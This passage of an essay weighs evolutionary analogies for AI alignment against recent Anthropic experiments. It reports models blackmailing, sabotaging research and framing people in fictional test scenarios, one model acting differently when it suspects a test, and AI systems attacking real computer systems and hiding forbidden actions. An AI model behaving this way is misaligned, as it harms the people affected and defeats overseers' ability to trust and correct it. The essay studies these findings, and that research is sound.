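Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to provide detailed lessons. He replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to reproduce successfully. She gives them a brain that learns and innate drives such as hunger, aversion to pain and curiosity. She tests them in Africa, where they behave much as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone until 2025.

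When she returns, she finds some people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and others satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games on the sofa. Her creations have invented choices that did not exist during her tests, and she did not foresee how their drives would respond to those choices. Byrnes expects AI developers to face similar surprises if their systems can invent new technology and ideas.

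The story avoids Pope's main objection because Ev designs a learning system and its rewards directly, as a programmer does. It also avoids the dispute about whether humans are a success, because Ev would be surprised by modern life whether she was horrified by it or pleased with it, which depends on what a reader supposes she wanted.

Unlike Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, real developers can watch their systems at work, retrain them and examine what goes on inside them. One reader of Byrnes's review adds that developers give far more detailed instructions. Ev had a few crude drives to work with, while today's language models learn from legal judgments, philosophy books and millions of personal stories about what people valued or resented.

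Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a difference, because people who approved each step could object as soon as an AI's new idea led somewhere they disliked. He doubts that people will keep approving each step, because an AI that can run a company has to work out things that nobody predicted, and its owners will not want to check every decision. He also thinks testing beforehand has limits, since he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

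Much of the disagreement about alignment therefore depends on how independently AI systems will work. But Ev is fictional, and all the evidence in her story comes from what humans did. Byrnes has made the comparison with programming closer, but humans are still the only case.

### Choosing a comparison

People can support almost any conclusion about AI by choosing a suitable animal. In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist compares AI to dogs rather than early humans. Breeders have made dogs loyal, and she expects that dogs also bred for intelligence would still be fairly loyal once they were cleverer than people. The pessimist replies that when breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got bullies that made their neighbours lay less. In another experiment, selection for small groups of insects produced insects that ate larvae, although the experimenters might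 have expected them to breed less.

Some critics of AI-risk arguments want every analogy to meet the same standard, whether its conclusion is alarming or comforting. This seems right. Anyone who rejects the analogy with dogs because training an AI is not like breeding should also reject the analogy with early humans, or explain which difference matters. The hen example is useful because it includes an explanation of the bullying. Breeders rewarded hens for success relative to their neighbours, and bullying was an easy way to achieve it. A developer can check whether an AI's training also rewards success relative to others.

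How much evidence an analogy needs also depends on its purpose. People use the evolutionary record to show that something can happen, to suggest ideas to test, or to estimate how often something happens.

Humans show that a process which selects only by results can produce an intelligent creature that understands those results and doesn't pursue them. This one case is enough to refute the claim that an AI must want whatever its developers reward, but few people defend that claim, and the optimist in the dialogue calls it "a really dumb idea". One case doesn't show how often selection produces such creatures, and they may be very rare.

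A single case can also suggest an idea, because the support for it will come from later tests. For example, natural selection gave our ancestors very sparse feedback, based only on how many copies of their genes survived, while AI developers can give feedback on every word a model writes. The optimist in the dialogue infers that AI systems should end up much closer to what their developers intended. The pessimist replies that developers can reward only what looks good to them. Both ideas came from thinking about apes, but researchers can test them on AI systems.

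It is much harder to estimate how often selection produces minds that do not adopt the standard that selected them. Yudkowsky and others have called human evolution the only known case in which an outside process of selection produced general intelligence, and humans did not adopt that standard. As with human aggression, there is only one case, so any estimate of how often AI training will turn out the same way depends mostly on what someone believed beforehand.

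Human evolution is probably even weaker evidence about AI training than most single cases, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. None of them could have wanted to maximise it, and selection cannot favour a desire that nobody has. Humans would therefore almost certainly have failed to pursue fitness whether AI training usually goes right or wrong, so their failure is very weak evidence for either possibility. A language model, by contrast, has read an enormous amount about what people want before its developers begin to shape its behaviour.

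Other animals also have drives that fail in new conditions. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to lead them to the sea but now sometimes leads them to street lamps. Such cases show that evolved drives often fail when the environment changes, but the same process, natural selection acting on genes, produced all of them. For a question about AI, the relevant sample consists of different kinds of training process, so adding more animals does not enlarge it. Whether evolution belongs in that sample is another reference-class problem.

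### Experiments on AI systems

Researchers can now train an AI in several ways and compare the results, so they no longer need to rely on animals. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after the company's models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios.

They first wanted to know why it happened. Until then, nearly all of Claude's safety training had been ordinary conversations, but in the scenarios it worked alone with tools such as email. They concluded that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which included many stories about untrustworthy machines. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as though some of its good behaviour was tied to the character called Claude.

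They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, which tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
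| About the same amount, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 1% |

The advice resembled the test much less than the other material did, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Training on it still worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely imitated the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of the character Claude should have, the rate was 19 per cent.

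Another weakness of training on imitations of the test was that it reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a separate, broader set of audits. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

In another set of experiments, the team had models read documents about Claude's intended character, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories did not mention blackmail, but the models' rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. When the researchers further trained a smaller model with rewards, the benefit lasted.

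These results give some support to both sides of the evolutionary argument. The results with imitation scenarios fit Yudkowsky's concern that an AI may behave well in the training cases and still have the wrong tendencies elsewhere. The results with advice count against the stronger claim that training cannot give an AI values that carry over to new situations. Explaining why an action was right worked better than showing the action alone, which suggests that explanations help values carry over. The history of apes could not have shown this.

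Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated behaviour from values more directly by having models read documents about how they were supposed to behave before training them on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on what they had read. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the same good behaviour can fit more than one set of values. But the developers also influenced which values the model acquired, and natural selection could not do that deliberately.

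Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

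That is hard to reconcile with the idea that good training automatically produces alignment, but it doesn't mean that most models behave badly most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, another Anthropic researcher calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Both judgements could be correct if the models usually behave well in familiar situations but do so less reliably in unfamiliar ones.

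### Ability and disposition in machines

AI systems with similar capabilities can behave differently, which suggests that intelligence does not determine how an agent behaves towards others. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 1 per cent with extra training that was not meant to change its intelligence. Anthropic's tests in November 2026 also found sharp differences in unsafe behaviour between successive highly capable models, though a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

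Giving copies of one AI model different training provides better evidence than most comparisons between species, because the copies differ only in what the experimenter changed. Claude models come from one company and share methods and data, so a list of them, like a list of related apes, would not be a set of independent cases. In current AI systems, at least, ability and disposition can vary separately, as they do in dogs.

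However, greater ability can make disposition harder to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The essay criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Lindsey adds that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes.

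The experiments also cannot rule out a sharp left turn. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists experience with earlier models among the reasons to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If the change came without warning, earlier models would look much the same whether or not it was coming, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence about later models.

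Byrnes tells a reader reassured by steady progress that today's models cannot settle a prediction about systems that learn in a different way. Human history cannot show whether those systems would lose their good behaviour either. The prediction becomes testable if the shift to such systems is gradual, which Byrnes thinks more likely than a jump in a single training run. Researchers could then give each new model the same alignment training and measure how well it holds up in unfamiliar situations that the model does not recognise as tests. If the training held up less well as models became better at learning on their own, that would support Soares's prediction with evidence from the kind of system it describes.
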